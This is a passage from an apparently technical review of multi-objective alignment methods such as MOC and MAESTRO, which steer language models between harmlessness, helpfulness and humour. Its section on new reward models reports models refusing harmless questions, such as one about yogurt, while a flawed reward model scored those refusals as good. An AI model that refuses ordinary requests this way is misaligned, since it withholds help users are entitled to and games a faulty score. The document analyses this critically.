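MOC put every group in the right order. It did the same for humour and helpfulness, though its lead in hypervolume was smaller there (17.034 against 16.660 in the closest group). This is reasonable evidence that the model learned to respond to the numbers in general instead of memorising eleven behaviours.

This was an easy test of interpolation, though, because no whole percentage is more than five points from a trained weight. A model that rounded 73% to 70% would have done nearly as well. The values of tau also suggest that each group had only about five requests, since with five requests, each pair out of order lowers tau by 0.2.

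MOC's hypervolumes are higher at the unseen weights than at the trained ones. He and colleagues measured the unseen outcomes from a reference point of (−3, −3), and a nearer reference point for the trained outcomes would explain the difference, so the higher values may not mean that MOC works better on mixtures it wasn't trained on. They also caution that the unseen weights, which were chosen at random, do not span the whole front, but that should lower the hypervolume rather than raise it.

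The reward models used in training scored all of these answers, and the researchers trained no separate models at the unseen weights. So the test can show that MOC's outcomes move in the requested order, but not how far each falls short of the best achievable result. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

Control was weaker when a request covered three qualities. Across eleven settings of the three, tau fell to 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour. Rewards-in-Context scored lower, at 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43.

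### MAESTRO and the worst-served mixtures

MOC samples from the same set of mixtures throughout training. The argument for changing the set is that a good average can hide bad results on some mixtures. Suppose 10% of the sampled mixtures are hard to serve, and an update would raise the blended reward by 0.1 on the other 90% but lower it by 0.1 on the hard ones. The average would rise by 0.08, so ordinary training would make the update, and users with the hard mixtures would get worse answers.

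MAESTRO, the method from Lee and colleagues, trains against the distribution that gives the current model the lowest average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the model's average blended reward at weights $w$. The Dirichlet distribution has one parameter for each quality, and both start at 1. If the parameters are unequal, the quality with the larger one gets more weight on average, so 6 and 2 give the first quality an average weight of 75%.

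Each round of training has two steps. The model first answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. For each quality, the algorithm compares every answer with the other seven and gives it a number between 0 and 1, so that a score with a wide range doesn't dominate. It blends these numbers with the requested weights and updates each parameter by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

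where $g_i$ estimates how much the average would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and η sets the size of the step. If a larger parameter would produce mixtures that the model already serves well, the update makes it smaller. The model then answers 64 more prompts with weights from the new distribution, and reinforcement learning raises the ordinary blended reward.

By this definition, the worst-served mixture is the one with the lowest blended reward, but another mixture may have more room for improvement. When two scores conflict, a balanced request often has a lower blended reward than an extreme one, even if the model gives the best possible answers to both. MAESTRO could then keep training on the 50/50 mixture after no further improvement was possible there. Lee and colleagues found that the extremes scored far above the centre, and that the distribution settled on mixtures in between.

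To isolate the effect of MAESTRO's moving distribution, the researchers trained the same model with the distribution's parameters fixed at 0.5, 1 or 5 for both qualities. For harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, a fixed value of 5 covered as wide a range as MAESTRO, but MAESTRO had a better trade-off at every point in that range. MAESTRO's advantage was larger for humour and helpfulness, where 5 was the worst of the three fixed values and all three covered parts of the range poorly.

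The main comparison, for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails prompts, averages five training runs of each method:

| Method | Lowest blended reward | Average blended reward | Hypervolume | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.976 | 8.790 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 1.124 | 9.475 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 0.828 | 6.603 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.766 | 7.717 | 20.37 |
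| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.320 | 10.590 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO's lead on the lowest blended reward is many times the standard deviation between its runs (0.029). Bone Soups, the closest rival, averages models trained on skewed mixtures instead of on single qualities. These methods differ from MAESTRO in more than the distribution of training weights, so the table can't show how much of the lead came from that distribution.

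MAESTRO's lead did not carry over to summarisation, where one score measured quality and the other measured faithfulness to the original. When each method was judged by its worst mixture, Bone Soups did best (−0.184 against −0.282), and MAESTRO came third on average blended reward. The two scores hardly conflict, so choosing different training mixtures could not help much.

Training a separate model for each of eleven mixtures took about eleven times as long as training MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the separate models, but they show this in charts and leave the separate models out of the numbers for repeated runs. Where MAESTRO did better, the separate model must have fallen short of the best possible result for its mixture, as apparently happened in the coverage study.

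All eleven test mixtures lay within the range that MAESTRO samples, so they were not held out in any strong sense. The more demanding tests changed the pair of qualities or the reward models.

### A new pair of qualities

Lee and colleagues tested whether models trained to mix harmlessness and helpfulness could also mix humour and helpfulness, and the reverse. The transferred models covered most of a front. Under the same instructions, the base model barely changed its answers and covered a range a quarter to a fifth as wide. MAESTRO's training evidently taught the model something about acting on percentages that applied beyond the pair it was trained on.

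It is less clear how much the model had learned, because helpfulness appears in both the training pair and the test pair. The humour scorer rewards brief, casual replies, and the helpfulness scorer rewards thorough ones. A model that had learned to write less as the helpfulness weight fell would therefore move in the right direction on both scores without being any funnier. A better test would use a pair that shares no attribute with the training pair, such as humour and harmlessness for a model trained on quality and faithfulness.

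### New reward models

When Lee and colleagues rescored the existing answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both, although the reward models used in training had scored it well on HH-RLHF. The researchers attribute the collapse to its design, since it learns to reproduce answers that earned particular scores from particular reward models and so depends heavily on those models.

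The new scorers also showed a Goodhart loss in every method on HH-RLHF. At mixtures with most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals positively, while the new one scored them negatively. As the weight on harmlessness increased from the middle of the range to the end, the fronts got worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the lost helpfulness was not a trade-off for safety.

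The likely cause is that the harmlessness reward model was trained on the red-teaming half of HH-RLHF, where refusing is usually the better reply, and was then used in training on ordinary questions as well. Red-teaming data contains few examples showing that refusing a harmless question, such as one about yogurt, is a bad answer.

This affects how to read the MOC results, which also come from HH-RLHF prompts and a harmlessness reward model built on GPT-2, apparently the same one. If so, some of MOC's high harmlessness scores, at both trained and unseen weights, may come from refusing harmless questions. A model that refuses more often as the harmlessness weight rises can still get a perfect tau, because its outcomes are in the right order. The same caution applies to MAESTRO's comparison with fixed distributions on HH-RLHF.

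### Differences between the four tests

The studies held out different things, and only two of them compared the results with direct training at intermediate mixtures:

| Study | Held out | Scorers | Direct training at the same mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Intermediate weights, for Rewarded Soups only | Training scorers and Gemini | Only at the extremes |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | Five weights, each 10 points from a trained one | Scorers from the Safe RLHF project | One run per weight |
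| He and colleagues | Random weights, at most 5 points from a trained one | Training reward models | None at the unseen weights |
| Lee and colleagues | A pair of qualities and the reward models | Training and held-out reward models | Eleven weights, in charts only |

Distance from the trained weights probably accounts for some of the differences in results. MOC always had a trained weight close by and showed no sign of trouble. Merging models 20 points apart gave scores between those of the neighbouring models, with some large misses. Rewarded Soups averaged models from opposite ends of the range and fell behind throughout the middle of the range. But the studies also differed in their methods, tasks and scorers, and none of the four removed a wide interval of weights from a conditioned model's training to see where its interpolation fails.

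Rewards-in-Context appears in both the MOC and the MAESTRO experiments, with widely varying results. It came a fairly close second to MOC at the trained weights on HH-RLHF, last in hypervolume on BeaverTails, and far behind under the new reward models. A ranking of methods by their training scores can therefore change when different reward models score them. Neither paper tests MOC under new reward models or compares it with MAESTRO.

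### Larger models and longer answers

The summarisation models in the CLP experiments had at most three billion parameters, and the other three studies used models with seven or eight billion, mostly from 2023. Larger models may well follow weights better, as the larger prompt-conditioned models did in the CLP experiments. For MOC, moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B raised the hypervolume only from 10.22 to 10.435, but the two models are close in size.

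Better steering would not correct errors in the reward models. If a safety reward model overrates refusals, a language model that more faithfully follows a request for 90% harmlessness will refuse more harmless questions, such as ones about yogurt. Results from a reward model built on GPT-2 can't establish whether current developers' reward models have the same flaw.

The MOC and MAESTRO evaluations also cut answers off at 128 tokens, about a hundred words. Many of the failures that make it hard to balance safety and helpfulness, such as padding or dangerous detail late in a reply, appear only in longer answers. A model that looked well balanced at a hundred words could behave quite differently at a thousand, and automatic scorers are least reliable on answers that long. In the UltraFeedback experiments by Tsoi and Dönmez, where some models' answers averaged more than 900 words, controlling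 repetition alone changed which qualities appeared to conflict.
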